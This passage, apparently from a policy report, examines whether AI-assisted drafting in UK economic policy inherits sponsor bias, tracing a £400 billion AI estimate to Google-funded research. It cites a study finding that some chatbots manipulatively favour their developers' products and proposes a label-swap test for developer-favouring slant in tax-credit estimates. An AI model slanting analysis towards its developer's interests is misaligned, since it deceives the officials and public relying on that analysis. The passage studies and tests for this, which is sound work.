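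The government more recently estimated that AI adoption and data investment could add £55 billion to £140 billion to output in 2030, with a central estimate of £120 billion for adoption. The minister called these estimates "hugely uncertain". The central estimate is less than a third of the original figure and much closer to the top of the new range than to the bottom, which the answer doesn't explain.

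This doesn't prove that Google's money inflated the first number. Public First's *Google's Impact* (2023) estimates that generative AI tools "could create over £400 billion in value", and "value" can include benefits that official measures of output leave out, such as people's free time. The two figures may therefore measure different things. A clear definition in the plan would have shown whether they do.

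Google did have an interest in a large estimate. Google's *How AI can bring new opportunity in the UK* cited the £400 billion figure and introduced a paper calling for a broad national programme on AI. Google's *AI's potential to tackle the UK's productivity puzzle* asked the government to guarantee AI training for all public sector workers, along with AI tools of the kind Google sells.

A drafting system could make this kind of problem worse. If it retrieves the £400 billion from the government's plan, its source line will name the government, not Google. A checker who opens the plan will find the number and may stop there. The provenance record should therefore trace each important figure to the document where it was first calculated, and name who paid for the work.

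It is less clear whether models themselves favour their developers. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots for several manipulative habits and found that some favoured their own developers' products. But recommending a product is quite different from estimating the effect of a tax, and there is little direct evidence on whether models slant economic analysis towards policies that would benefit their developers.

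The tax credit is a policy of that kind. If it covers computer servers as well as factory machines, AI companies would be among the main beneficiaries, since they and their partners spend heavily on data centres. The ministry can test for bias by giving the model two copies of the same artificial tax data, one labelled "servers" and the other "machine tools". If the model estimates that the credit recovers 45% of its cost for servers and 35% for machine tools, the label alone has added 10 percentage points.

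That gap could also come from a sincere belief, expressed in the training text, that investment in computers raises productivity more. Running the test on models from several developers would show whether one stands out, but it would miss a shared bias, which is possible because all the large AI companies would gain from a credit for servers. To find such a bias, the ministry needs an estimate from fixed code or from an economist working without AI.
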